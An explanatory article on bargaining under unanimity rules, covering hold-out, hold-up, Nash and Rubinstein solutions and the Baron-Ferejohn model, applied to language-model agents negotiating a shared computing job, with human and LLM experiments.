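# Bargaining and Hold-Up Among AI Agents When Everyone Must Agree

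## What it means to need everyone's agreement

Under a unanimity rule, a joint action goes ahead only if every party consents. Many treaties work this way, and so does the sale of a house with several owners. Each party holds a veto, the power to stop the action by refusing consent. If the others stand to gain from the action, they may pay a party a good deal not to use its veto.

Economists use two theories to study this problem. Bargaining theory is about how parties divide a gain they can get only by agreeing, and how they sometimes lose it. In mechanism design, economists start from a desirable outcome and look for rules for offers, votes and payments that would lead self-interested parties to it. They developed both theories for people, firms and states, but the logic doesn't require a person to make the offers. Researchers have begun to give the same problems to language-model agents,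 programs in which a large language model chooses the actions (here, the offers, votes and investments).

### Five agents and one job

Suppose a computing job is worth $100k and runs only if five firms each release one input: a dataset, processors, storage, a network link and access to a model. An AI agent negotiates for each firm and can release or withhold that firm's input. No input has a substitute, so each agent can veto the job.

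What a firm gets if there is no agreement is its fallback payoff. The surplus is the total gain from agreement over all the fallback payoffs. If V is the value of the job and d₁ to d₅ are the five fallback payoffs, the surplus is

S = V − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅).

In the simplest version, the inputs would sit idle without a deal, so the fallback payoffs are zero and the surplus is the full $100k. If each firm could instead rent out its input for $12k, the surplus would be $40k.

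An agent that considers only its firm's money will accept any share at least as large as the firm's fallback payoff. If S is zero or more, all five agents will therefore accept a division that gives each firm its fallback payoff plus a fifth of the surplus, which comes to $20k each in the second case. If S is negative, the $100k is less than the firms' combined fallback payoffs, so no division passes.

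This condition determines whether agreement is possible, but the agents must still bargain over which of the acceptable terms to adopt. With zero fallback payoffs, an equal split is acceptable to all five agents, and so is a split that gives one firm $96k and the others $1k each.

Often the whole gain also goes to one party. If the client pays the full $100k to the firm that owns the model, the other four have no reason to take part until they receive a side payment, a transfer made to a party in return for its consent or action. In a variant of the example, a sixth agent, the assembler, collects the $100k, buys the five consents one by one, and keeps whatever is left.

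### Hold-out and hold-up

The two terms sound alike, and both describe a party that extracts money from others who need it, but they rest on different facts.

Hold-out is refusing or delaying consent that others need, to be paid more for it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give a standard case in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A landowner needs the neighbours' consent for a zoning variance, which is permission to use a plot in a way the local ordinance forbids. If all of them must agree, the most stubborn can hold out for the whole surplus. Suppose the variance is worth $200k to the landowner and costs each of ten neighbours $5k. Nine sign for $8k each, payable if the variance goes through. The tenth refuses to sign for less than $120k, and paying that still leaves the landowner $8k better off than giving up.

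However, a neighbour who refuses is not necessarily holding out. If the tenth neighbour's house would really lose $170k in value, the total losses of $215k exceed the $200k gain, and the project ought to fail. The landowner can't tell this refusal from a hold-out, because only the neighbour knows the fallback payoff behind it.

Hold-up occurs when one party bargains for the value of another's investment after the cost is sunk. Suppose a supplier must spend $40k adapting its equipment to make parts for one buyer. The parts are worth $100k to the buyer and cost a further $20k to produce, so the trade would create a total gain of $40k, which a price of $80k would split equally. But the two firms have not agreed on a price in advance. Once the supplier has adapted the equipment, which is useless for any other customer, it cannot recover the $40k, so it does better to accept any price above $20k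 than to walk away. The buyer offers $45k. The supplier accepts and ends up $15k worse off than if it had never started. A supplier that expects this will not adapt its equipment, and both firms will lose a profitable trade.

Hold-up requires a sunk investment and can occur between just two parties. Hold-out requires only that someone's consent is still missing, so it can happen before anybody has spent anything. Both can occur in the computing job. The dataset agent may hold out by waiting until the other four have signed and then asking for most of the surplus. The network firm may face hold-up if it spends $15k on a dedicated link before the terms are fixed, because the other agents may then bargain as though the link had cost nothing. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines hold-up between language models.

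A party can sink its investment into information as well as equipment. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but inspecting it gives the buyer the very thing for sale. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow and describes it as a close relative of hold-up. The dataset agent faces it as soon as the others ask for a sample. The paper calls the problem particularly acute among AI agents because they can process and exploit what they learn at scale.

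### The case for unanimity and the case against it

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic case for unanimity in an 1896 essay on taxation. He wanted parliament to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it. He reasoned that if the spending is worth more than it costs, there is some way to share the cost that leaves everybody better off, so everybody can vote for it. If no such division was found, Wicksell took that as the "sole possible" proof that the project was not worth its cost (quoted in Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell: A Consistent Marginalist*). This is the condition on S from the computing job, applied to a state. Wicksell also argued from justice that nobody can complain if he gets a benefit he himself thinks is worth the price, as *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006) explains.

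A project can win everyone's consent even if some people don't gain from it directly. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this in *The Rule of Unanimity* with a smoking factory chimney. The neighbours want a machine that removes the smoke, but the factory's owners don't want to buy it. A scheme that taxes the neighbours and subsidises the owners can win the assent of both, provided the damage is greater than the cost of the machine. When interests differ, therefore, unanimity is workable only with side payments.

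Buchanan had been thinking about unanimity in public spending since 1949, under Wicksell's influence, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*. He and Tullock added a cost of requiring unanimity. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group of N members before knowing which decisions will come up. Two costs depend on k, the number of members who must agree before the group acts.

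One is what they call external cost, the present value of what the person expects to lose through other people's decisions. It is highest at k = 1, when any single member can commit the group. In their example, any resident of a town may order street repairs at the common expense, so the town repairs far too many streets. The cost falls as k rises and reaches zero at k = N, because nobody consents to a loss he can prevent.

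Majority rule readily allows such losses. *The Structure of the Models* describes five people who must divide a lot of manna from heaven by simple majority, so any three can decide. Suppose the five firms had bound themselves to majority voting, and that each input could earn $30k elsewhere. The job yields $100k and displaces $150k of other earnings, so it should not run. Three agents can pass it anyway and split the $100k among their own firms. Each of those firms gains about $3k, while the other two lose $30k each, so the job would fail if unanimity were required.

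The other cost is that of deciding, which is the time and effort spent reaching agreement plus the value of bargains that are never made. It rises with k, and Buchanan and Tullock expect it to rise steeply as k approaches N. When k is low, a member who demands exorbitant terms gains nothing, because the others can turn to somebody else. When k = N, they can't replace anyone, so each voter has what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)" and can gain by being stubborn.

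The best rule for this person is the k that minimizes the sum of the two costs. The figures below are illustrative and show the costs for a group of five, in thousands of dollars.

| Members who must agree (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of being outvoted | 40 | 25 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Cost of deciding | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 30 |
| Sum | 40 | 27 | 19 | 15 | 30 |

In this example, requiring four votes out of five gives the lowest sum. But if being outvoted did four times as much harm, the sum would be 33 at k = 4 and still 30 at k = 5, so unanimity would be best. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity where a group can redraw property rights, and to accept less where the stakes are lower. A group can unanimously agree to decide later matters by majority without contradicting itself, since no member knows at that stage who will be on the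 losing side.

The jump in the second row comes from the loss of alternatives, which a small change in the rule can restore, as the zoning case shows. Some towns allow a variance unless 20 per cent of the nearby owners protest. Under that rule, an owner who turns down a fair offer may not find enough others to join the protest, and would then get nothing. For the same reason, it is easier to get three consents out of five than three out of three.

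Buchanan and Tullock are less clear about what the cost of deciding consists of. In one chapter they write that agreement under unanimity "would normally be almost impossible". In another they hold that rational parties will eventually reach an efficient bargain, however many of them there are, and that the loss is the effort spent reaching it. The difference matters to the five firms, which would much rather haggle for a month and then run the job than never run it. Buchanan and Tullock's cost curve cannot show which account is right, because they argue that its shape is plausible and do not derive it from a model of how people bargain. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, describe the curve as a conjecture, note how little game theory there is on delay under different voting rules, and build a model to supply the missing foundation.

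Miettinen and Vanberg cite a 2019 European Commission statement that unanimity had blocked key proposals on growth and tax for years, and a December 2002 deadline that World Trade Organization members missed because one of them prevented consensus. Cases like these also weaken Wicksell's test, because if a party can refuse in the hope of better terms, a failed vote no longer proves that the project was worthless. According to Thomas, Wicksell worried that a minority with a veto could cause injustice through obstruction, and he accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable alternative.

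### Where AI agents need everyone's consent

A unanimity rule can exist without anyone voting for it. Buchanan and Tullock observe that purely voluntary agreement among private parties already amounts to one, because each party must receive enough to consent. The computing job is an example, since it needs all five inputs and a contract binds only the firms whose agents accept it. Lowering the threshold to four votes out of five would achieve nothing unless the firms had first agreed that an outvoted firm must release its input.

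Agents can also need everyone's consent to leave an arrangement. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on binding agreements, points out that no outside mechanism can keep a sovereign state in a treaty it wants to quit, but such mechanisms are easy to set up for software agents. The agents can place collateral in escrow, post bonds that they forfeit on exit, or let a shared protocol execute the agreement. An agent then needs the others' cooperation to leave. The paper recommends this design where feasible because it makes an agreement that includes everybody more stable. The drawback is that an agent whose circumstances change must buy its release, and each of the others can hold out for more. The paper also warns that an agreement that is efficient for the agents may be a cartel from everyone else's point of view.

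In other systems, the protocol requires full agreement. The language-model agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) must settle on a single whole number. The game stops once 66% of them vote to stop, but they succeed only if all the honest agents have proposed the same value, so a large majority cannot guarantee success. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) proposes a framework for authorising joint action among agents, with unanimity as its standard. It concedes that holdouts and strategic vetoes are a serious objection, and it therefore permits lower thresholds while openly recording that they bind some parties without their authorisation.

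These models, proposals and test systems show where an agent could sell its consent, but they are not evidence that deployed agents have done so. Deadlock can also occur without hold-out. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a feasibility study, describes AI modules with vetoes that rejected every proposal under a unanimity rule, although all the proposals met the hard constraints. The logged objections concerned the proposals' merits. Modules that checked proofs objected to the efficient designs, while modules that checked efficiency objected to the designs with clear proofs. The modules were not asking for side payments, so offering them would not have helped. To establish hold-out in a commercial system, an investigator would need to know both the offer that an agent refused and that agent's fallback payoff at the time.

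## How vetoes divide the gains when nothing is hidden

A refusal is hard to interpret when only the refusing party knows its fallback payoff. Bargaining theorists therefore usually start with an easier case, in which every party knows the value of the joint action, everyone's fallback payoff and how much everyone minds waiting. They can then work out what a veto is worth before they consider bluffing or concealment.

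### Equal gains over the fallback payoffs

John Nash proposed the standard solution for two parties in 1950, and it extends to any number. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, rather than modeling the haggling, and showed that only one settlement meets them all. The settlement should leave no gain unclaimed and give identical amounts to parties in identical positions. It should not depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff, and it should stay the same if options the parties did not choose are removed.

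The settlement that meets these conditions maximizes the product of the parties' gains. In the computing job from the previous section, if xᵢ is what firm i receives and dᵢ is its fallback payoff, the product is

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)(x₃ − d₃)(x₄ − d₄)(x₅ − d₅).

The shares must add up to V, the value of the job. Whenever one firm's gain is larger than another's, shifting a little money to the firm with the smaller gain raises the product. At the maximum, therefore, all the gains are equal, and firm i gets

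xᵢ = dᵢ + S/5,

where S is the surplus. (This assumes that each agent cares only about its firm's expected money.) If the network firm could rent out its link for $30k and the other four inputs would sit idle, the surplus would be $70k. Each firm would gain $14k, so the network firm would end up with $44k and the others with $14k each. All five firms have the same veto, but the network firm gets more because it has less to lose if the talks fail.

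### Taking turns

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a series of offers. Two parties take turns as proposer, the party that makes the offer. The other party either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own offer a round later. Delay reduces the value of a deal by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of one unit received a round later. A patient party has a δ close to 1.

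Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing its own plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This requirement rules out empty threats, so a party can't influence the other by threatening to refuse an offer it would in fact accept.

Suppose the parties share one discount factor, and the proposer always keeps a share x. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer a round later and keeps x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and no more, so 1 − x = δx, and

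x = 1/(1 + δ).

With $100k to divide and δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps about $52.6k and the responder gets $47.4k. They agree in the first round. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of proposing first disappears, and the division approaches the equal split that Nash's solution gives.

No other equilibrium exists. Let M be the largest share a proposer can get in any equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm, and always accepts more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Both inequalities can hold only if M and m equal 1/(1 + δ).

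If the parties have different discount factors, the one that proposes first gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) of the gains, where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the responder's. A proposer with δ = 0.8 who faces a responder with δ = 0.9 keeps only about 36%. If the more patient party proposes first, it keeps about 71%.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) compared this formula with the prices that language models negotiate. One copy of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra played a seller whose cost was $1,000, and another played a buyer whose value for the item ranged from $1,000 to $2,900. Each knew both figures. The formula gives the seller a fraction of the gain, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and that fraction depends only on the discount factors. The seller's fraction was indeed fairly steady once the buyer's value reached $2,000. It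 averaged about 78% when the prompt told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, and about 63% when it told them to be patient.

The test is weaker than it looks because the prompts did not state a discount factor. Deng and colleagues inferred δ from the prices, getting about 0.28 for the hurried agents and 0.59 for the patient ones. So they checked only whether the fraction stayed constant and whether it moved in the right direction with the instructions. A seller that opened high and conceded by habit might pass the same check. A stronger test would state the discount factors in the prompt and check whether the models reached the predicted price. In another version, both agents were hurried but only the buyer knew both figures, and the seller's advantage disappeared.

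Deng and colleagues present their findings as a proof of concept and note that the results may change as models improve. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is now several generations old. Later experiments tested groups of language-model agents under unanimity and majority rule. Rubinstein's formula does not cover these groups because it applies only to two parties.

### Why a third party changes the answer

Rubinstein's result no longer holds when a third party joins and all three must agree. If the parties are patient enough, any division of the gains can occur in equilibrium. The argument comes from an example by Avner Shaked, which later writers usually cite through Herrero (1985) and Sutton (1986).

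It works for the five agents too. Suppose fallback payoffs are zero, δ is 0.9, and everyone expects the dataset firm to get the entire $100k. Every agent proposes this split when its turn comes. The network agent considers proposing $20k for each firm instead, which four of the five would seem to prefer.

But suppose the agents also share an expectation about what happens when a proposer departs from the usual offer. They expect the first responder, in a fixed order, who is offered less than $25k to refuse. From the next round on, every agent proposes to give that responder the whole $100k. The responder can accept $20k now or refuse and get $100k a round later, which is worth $90k now. It refuses, so the network agent gains nothing by departing from the usual offer.

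There is always such a responder, because a proposer that keeps anything for itself leaves less than $100k for four others, so at least one of them must get less than $25k. The threat is also credible, because the party that carries it out profits from doing so. If somebody later departs from the new arrangement, the agents respond the same way. The argument does not depend on favouring the dataset firm, so the agents could equally sustain an equal split, or $96k for one firm and $1k for each of the others.

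With n parties, the argument works if δ is at least 1/(n − 1), which is 1/4 for five parties, 1/2 for three and 1 for two. An impatient party's δ is below 1, so the argument fails for two parties, which is why Rubinstein's answer is unique. A lone responder who expects the whole sum next round will accept δ of it today, and the proposer can pay that and keep the rest, but with five parties the proposer can't afford four responders who might each have to be paid $90k.

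*Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2002) points out that sufficiently patient parties can sustain any division under majority rule as well, so unanimity is not the reason that any division is possible. Even if the parties are fully rational and fully informed, the theory does not predict who gets what. The outcome depends on what the parties expect of one another.

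To get a definite prediction, economists usually consider only stationary strategies. These depend on who is proposing, what the offer is and how much there is to divide, but not on what happened in earlier rounds. A rejected offer therefore doesn't affect later talks, so nobody can be rewarded for having refused it. This usually leaves a single equilibrium payoff for each party. However, stationarity is a simplifying assumption, and parties with good memories need not behave that way.

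### The price of a vote

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of bargaining by vote in 1989. A group of n parties divides one unit of money. Each round, one party is drawn at random, with equal probability, to propose a division. The proposal passes if q parties vote for it, including the proposer. If it fails, the next round starts with another draw. Fallback payoffs are zero, and all parties have the same discount factor δ.

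Let w be what a party expects to get at the start of a round, before chance picks the proposer. If an offer fails, the party can expect w a round later, which is worth δw now. It therefore votes for any offer that gives it at least δw, so δw is the least a proposer must offer to win its vote.

The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own, so it offers δw to that many other agents and nothing to the rest, and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δw. It prefers this to a failed offer, which would leave it with only δw.

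It remains to find w. Since the offer passes at once, the parties share out the full unit. They are all in the same position before the draw, so each expects an equal part of it, and w = 1/n. The price of a vote is therefore δ/n, and the proposer keeps

1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

With five firms, δ = 0.9 and a job worth $100k, a vote costs $18k. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, how the division depends on the number of votes needed.

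| Votes needed, including the proposer's | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer keeps | 64 | 46 | 28 |
| Each firm whose vote it buys gets | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Number of firms that get nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The price of a vote is $18k in every column, including unanimity. An agent with a veto, Buchanan and Tullock's monopolist of consent, can't charge more because rejecting an offer doesn't let it dictate the next one. It has only a one-in-five chance of being drawn to make that offer, and the delay shrinks the total gains by a tenth. The veto does protect a firm from being left out and paid nothing, which happens to two firms when three votes are enough.

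Before the draw, each firm expects $20k under all three rules, so a firm that cares only about its average earnings has no reason to prefer one of them. A firm that dislikes risk should prefer unanimity. As firms become more patient and δ approaches 1, the proposer's share under unanimity falls to $20k, the same as everyone else's. When three votes are enough, it falls only to $60k, because the proposer can still leave two firms out.

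In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the first offer passes under every voting rule, so requiring everyone's consent wastes nothing. The great time and effort that Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimous decisions to take must therefore come from something the model leaves out. Miettinen and Vanberg, for instance, get delay by letting parties commit, before bargaining starts, to refusing low offers.

### One veto instead of five

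A veto is worth far more to a party if the others don't have one. Suppose a deal needs three votes out of five, including the model firm's. Let w now be what the model firm expects to get before the draw, and u what each of the other four expects. As before, the model firm must be offered δw to vote yes, and any other party must be offered δu.

When the model firm proposes, it buys the votes of two other firms and keeps 1 − 2δu. When another firm proposes, it has to pay the model firm δw. Since the model firm proposes one time in five,

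w = (1/5)(1 − 2δu) + (4/5)δw.

The expected payoffs add up to the whole, so w + 4u = 1. Solving the two equations gives

w = (2 − δ)/(10 − 9δ).

At δ = 0.9, the model firm expects about $58k and each of the other four about $11k. At δ = 0.99, the model firm expects about $93k. A coalition needs the model firm but not all of the other four, so those four compete for a place in it and accept low payments for their votes.

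The same method gives the expected payoffs when more firms hold a veto. The figures below are in thousands of dollars, for δ = 0.9. At least three firms must agree, including every firm with a veto.

| Number of firms with a veto | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm with a veto expects | – | 58 | 41 | 31 | 24 | 20 |
| Each firm without a veto expects | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | – |

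When all five firms have a veto, each expects $20k, the same as when none does. A firm gains from a veto only at the expense of firms that lack one. The worst position is to be the only firm without a veto, because the other four must all be paid for their votes, and those votes are enough to pass a deal.

Winter (1996) found that, in committees, a veto player's share grows towards the whole as the losses from delay become small. In a laboratory experiment by Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), committees with one veto player took longer to agree than those without one. Nunnari (2021) studied groups that bargain repeatedly, with each agreement staying in force until another replaces it, and found that the division moves over time towards giving the veto player nearly everything.

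### When the surplus changes over time

In Baron and Ferejohn's model the parties always divide the same amount, so waiting can only do harm. But the value of an agreement often changes during the talks. The creditors of a bankrupt company may do better to wait for its prospects to improve, and they then have to agree on when to settle as well as how to divide the money. Unanimity leads to better timing than majority rule does.

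Eraslan and Merlo give an example with three parties and a discount factor of 0.99. In each round, the surplus is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Delay reduces the value of the surplus so little that the parties maximize their combined payoff by waiting until it is 2.

Under unanimity, if all three parties expect the group to wait, continuing is worth 0.653 to each, or 1.96 in total. A proposer that finds a surplus of 1 can't give everyone that much, so the group waits.

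Under majority rule the group may also wait, but it may instead settle for 1. Suppose everyone expects the group to accept any surplus that comes up. Continuing is then worth 0.495 to each party, or 1.485 in total, about a quarter less than under unanimity. A proposer facing a surplus of 1 can offer one responder 0.495 for its vote and keep 0.505, so it settles at once, as everyone expected. The responder accepts because it may be left out next time.

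In general, a proposer under unanimity settles only if the surplus is enough to give every party what it could expect from waiting. The group as a whole should settle under the same condition. When only q votes are needed, the surplus has to cover what just q parties expect from waiting, and the proposer can ignore what the others would have gained. Eraslan and Merlo prove that, in stationary equilibria, the total payoff under unanimity is never lower than under any rule that needs fewer votes. They attribute the loss under majority rule to missing contracts, since it would disappear if the parties could commit in advance to bargaining only within a fixed coalition.

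Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested this prediction on 288 students at the University of California, San Diego. Groups of three started with $24 to divide. The proposer could make an offer or pass. After a failed offer or a pass, there was a 20% chance that the computer ended the game and everybody got nothing. Otherwise the group went on to another round, in which the budget was equally likely to be $24 or a larger sum, which was $48 in some sessions and $96 in others. Participants played twelve games each and could send each other messages.

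If the players in the $48 version expect to settle in every round, each expects $12 from a new round, a third of the average budget of $36. The risk that the game ends first reduces this to $9.60, so the proposer must offer that much to buy a vote. Under majority rule it buys one vote and keeps $14.40 of the $24, so it should settle. Under unanimity it must buy two votes and would keep only $4.80, less than the $9.60 it can expect from passing, so it should wait. In the $96 version a vote costs $16, and groups should wait under both rules.

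The table shows how often groups failed to settle when the budget was small, as Agranov and colleagues report it.

| Larger budget | Rule | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | Majority | 0% | 54% |
| $48 | Unanimity | 100% | 80% |
| $96 | Majority | 100% | 73% |
| $96 | Unanimity | 100% | 95% |

Groups that needed unanimity waited more often than majority groups in both versions, which fits the theory's prediction that any difference between the rules would go in this direction. But the theory also predicts that majority groups with a $48 budget never wait, and they waited more than half the time. Agranov and colleagues suggest that players shared more equally than the model assumes, and so had little reason to fear being left out. Proposers in majority groups were also more likely to wait after the players had talked about equality.

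The difference came from how members voted, since proposers in the $48 version passed about half the time under either rule. When proposers offered to divide the $24, the others rejected 7% of the offers under majority rule and 58% under unanimity. A single no vote caused almost half of the rejections under unanimity. Even equal splits of the $24 failed 43% of the time under unanimity, though equal splits almost always passed in sessions where the budget never changed. Most of these voters seem to have been refusing to settle early rather than holding out for a larger share than the others, because unanimity groups nearly always split the larger budget equally too.

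Waiting paid off when the stakes were high. In their online appendix, Agranov and colleagues report that with $96 at stake, unanimity groups earned $56.25 on average and majority groups earned $47.13. With $48 at stake, both earned about $26, although the theory predicts that unanimity groups would earn $8 more. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to bad luck, because the computer happened to end the unanimity groups' games unusually often.

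### Unequal fallback payoffs

The parties in these models are identical, but real parties usually differ in how much they have to lose. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) adds fallback payoffs to the Baron-Ferejohn model. After each failed offer, the talks continue with probability δ. Otherwise they break down for good, and every party receives its own fallback payoff.

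Under unanimity, the price of party i's vote is dᵢ + δS/n. Before the proposer is randomly chosen, party i expects dᵢ + S/n, which is Nash's settlement, now derived from offers and votes. If all fallback payoffs are zero, the price of a vote is δ/n of the total, as in Baron and Ferejohn. The parties agree at once whenever S is positive, and a better fallback payoff always brings a party more money.

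Under majority rule, a good fallback payoff can hurt the party that has it. Proposers would have to offer that party more to win its vote, so they seek votes from others instead. The party with the highest fallback payoff never has the highest expected payoff, and may expect less than it would get if the talks broke down. The parties can even pass an agreement that leaves all of them worse off than a breakdown would, including those who voted yes.

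Unanimity doesn't necessarily divide the gains more equally than majority rule. A party with a high fallback payoff can secure a high share because the others can't reach a deal without it. Eraslan and Merlo (2017), in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, find something similar when parties differ in how much surplus they could bring to the deal. Unanimity may then give more unequal outcomes than majority rule.

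Miller and colleagues tested their model with 240 students in Bilbao. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, and after each failed offer the talks had a one-in-three chance of breaking down. The fallback payoffs were 20 tokens each, or 0, 20 and 40, or 0, 0 and 60. They always added up to 60, which left a surplus of 40. Each participant played 30 games under one of the two rules.

When fallback payoffs were equal, 77% of first offers passed under majority rule, compared with 46% under unanimity. The table shows the results for unequal fallback payoffs. It lists average payoffs, in tokens, in the same order as the fallback payoffs.

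| Fallback payoffs | Rule | First offers that passed | Predicted payoffs | Observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

Under unanimity, the order of payoffs matched the theory, and the player with the best fallback payoff earned the most. Under majority rule, the other players left that player out more often, but this clearly reduced its earnings only when its fallback payoff was 60.

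Under unanimity, most first offers failed, although the theory predicts that the first offer always passes and no surplus is wasted. The unanimity groups captured only about three-fifths of the 40-token surplus, while the majority groups captured nearly nine-tenths. The player with a fallback payoff of 60 averaged 58.7, slightly less than it would have received if no agreement had been possible.

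Players with good fallback payoffs mostly asked for less than the theory allows, so excessive demands on their part do not seem to explain the failed agreements. Some offers failed because they were too equal. Players with a fallback payoff of 60 were offered 51 tokens on average, less than they would get if bargaining broke down. Players with no fallback payoff also rejected offers that would have left them better off. When the player with 60 proposed to keep 70 and give the others 15 each, the offer passed only 30% of the time, although the others would get nothing in a breakdown.

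Miller and colleagues argue that these refusals can't all be part of an equilibrium, even a complicated one in which players reward each other for refusing. In any equilibrium, a player who casts the only vote against an offer must expect to get at least as much from refusing as the offer would have given them, because accepting would have ended the game. But players with a fallback payoff of zero who cast the only negative vote lost substantially by it on average.

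A simpler explanation is that people make mistakes more often when they lose less by them. When the fallback payoffs were 20 each, going on to another round was worth about 26 tokens under unanimity, so a player who refused 33 tokens in an equal split gave up about 7. Under majority rule, a player who refused half of the 100 tokens gave up about 22. A mistaken refusal is also more likely to change the outcome under unanimity, because a single vote against the offer defeats it.

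The gap between the rules varies a good deal. In two earlier experiments by Miller and Vanberg, without fallback payoffs, 70% and 74% of first offers passed under unanimity, against 87% and 88% under majority rule. Miller and colleagues cite work by Agranov and Tergiman in which letting players talk eliminated costly delay under unanimity. This may not hold everywhere, since players in the later experiment with the unchanging $24 budget could talk and still rejected 26% of the offers under unanimity, against 8% under majority rule.

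Parties can also disagree about how strong their positions are, even if nobody hides anything. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2005) models parties that may each overestimate their own bargaining power. Moderate optimism does no harm if the game is long enough, but extreme optimism can cause harmful delay, because the parties together expect more than there is to divide. Majority rule may then be more efficient than unanimity, since a proposer needs to satisfy fewer optimists.

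## Failing to find an offer that everyone accepts

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer knows the least that each voter will accept and makes an offer that passes at once. A real proposer can misjudge this and offer terms that somebody has good reason to refuse, even though better terms were available. The parties may also keep making proposals that never match. Someone who sees only the final vote could easily mistake these failures for hold-outs, but they are not, because nobody gains from them.

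Suppose each of the five firms in the computing job could earn $12k elsewhere, and the assembler offers $20k to four of them and $11k to the dataset firm. The dataset agent votes no, and the job fails. The dataset firm would have lost $1k by agreeing, and the assembler could have offered every firm $13k and kept $35k for itself. The vote record still shows one agent blocking a job worth $100k.

Comparing the refused offer with the fallback payoffs would reveal the mistake. Records of what the parties asked for beforehand also help, because they show whether anyone suggested workable terms and who kept those terms from being put to a vote.

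| What the records show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No possible deal would have paid every party its fallback payoff | Agreement was impossible |
| The refused offer paid the refuser less than its fallback payoff, but a deal acceptable to everyone existed | The proposer missed it |
| The refused offer paid the refuser more than its fallback payoff, and more offers could follow | Hold-out, a mistake, or a belief that the vote was already lost |
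| The parties wanted nothing in particular, but their proposals never matched | They failed to converge |

### The compromise that never reached the ballot

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had three copies of one language model each represent a group, with instructions to get the best payoff for it. One copy, the proposer, picked a plan from a list of four and put it to a vote. The plan took effect only if all three copies voted yes. Otherwise, each group received its fallback payoff.

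The plan that paid the proposer the most always benefited two groups at the expense of the third. Before the proposer chose, the third group's representative could publicly request a plan, but the request was not binding. The payoffs in one game were as follows:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Remaining group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
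| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer offered plan 2, which would have cost the requesting group nine points. That group's representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

The offer was a poor choice even for the proposer's own group, which ended up with 41 points when plan 4 would have given it 57. The proposer could make only one offer, so it could not have been starting high to concede later, and the requesting representative could not have been waiting for a better offer. The representative had already asked for a plan that would have left everyone better off, and it refused an offer that would have meant a loss.

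Plan 2 has the largest total, with 181 points compared to 169 for plan 1. If the points had been money and the rules had allowed side payments, the proposer could have given the requesting group 10 points and everyone would have gained. Without side payments, only plans 1 and 4 could pass.

In his main experiment, Ali ran 60 games of this type with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Two copies of the proposer played each game. Both received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain under each plan, as in the last column of the table.

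Of the 60 games, 6 ended in an agreement that benefited all three groups when played without the counts, and 31 did when played with them. In 26 games only the copy with the counts ended in such an agreement, and in one game only the copy without them did. The difference is 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.8 to 58.5.

The failures all came from the choice of offer. The voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. The other 83 offers would each have reduced the requesting group's points, and its representative voted against every one. In all 60 games, that representative had asked for a plan that helped everyone.

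With the counts, the proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone in 52% of games, compared with 10% without them. But two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have done about as well, offering one of them half the time on average. A proposer that simply forwarded the request would have offered such a plan every time. Ali did not put the offers from these two simpler methods to a vote, but the voters' record suggests they would have passed.

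The model without the counts did much worse than chance because it usually chose the plan that paid its own group the most and did not account for the veto. The counts may have led the model to predict the votes, or it may just have learned to pick a plan marked "3". Its choices don't show which. When it had the counts and offered a mutual gain, it chose the requested plan 17 times and the plan that paid its own group more 14 times.

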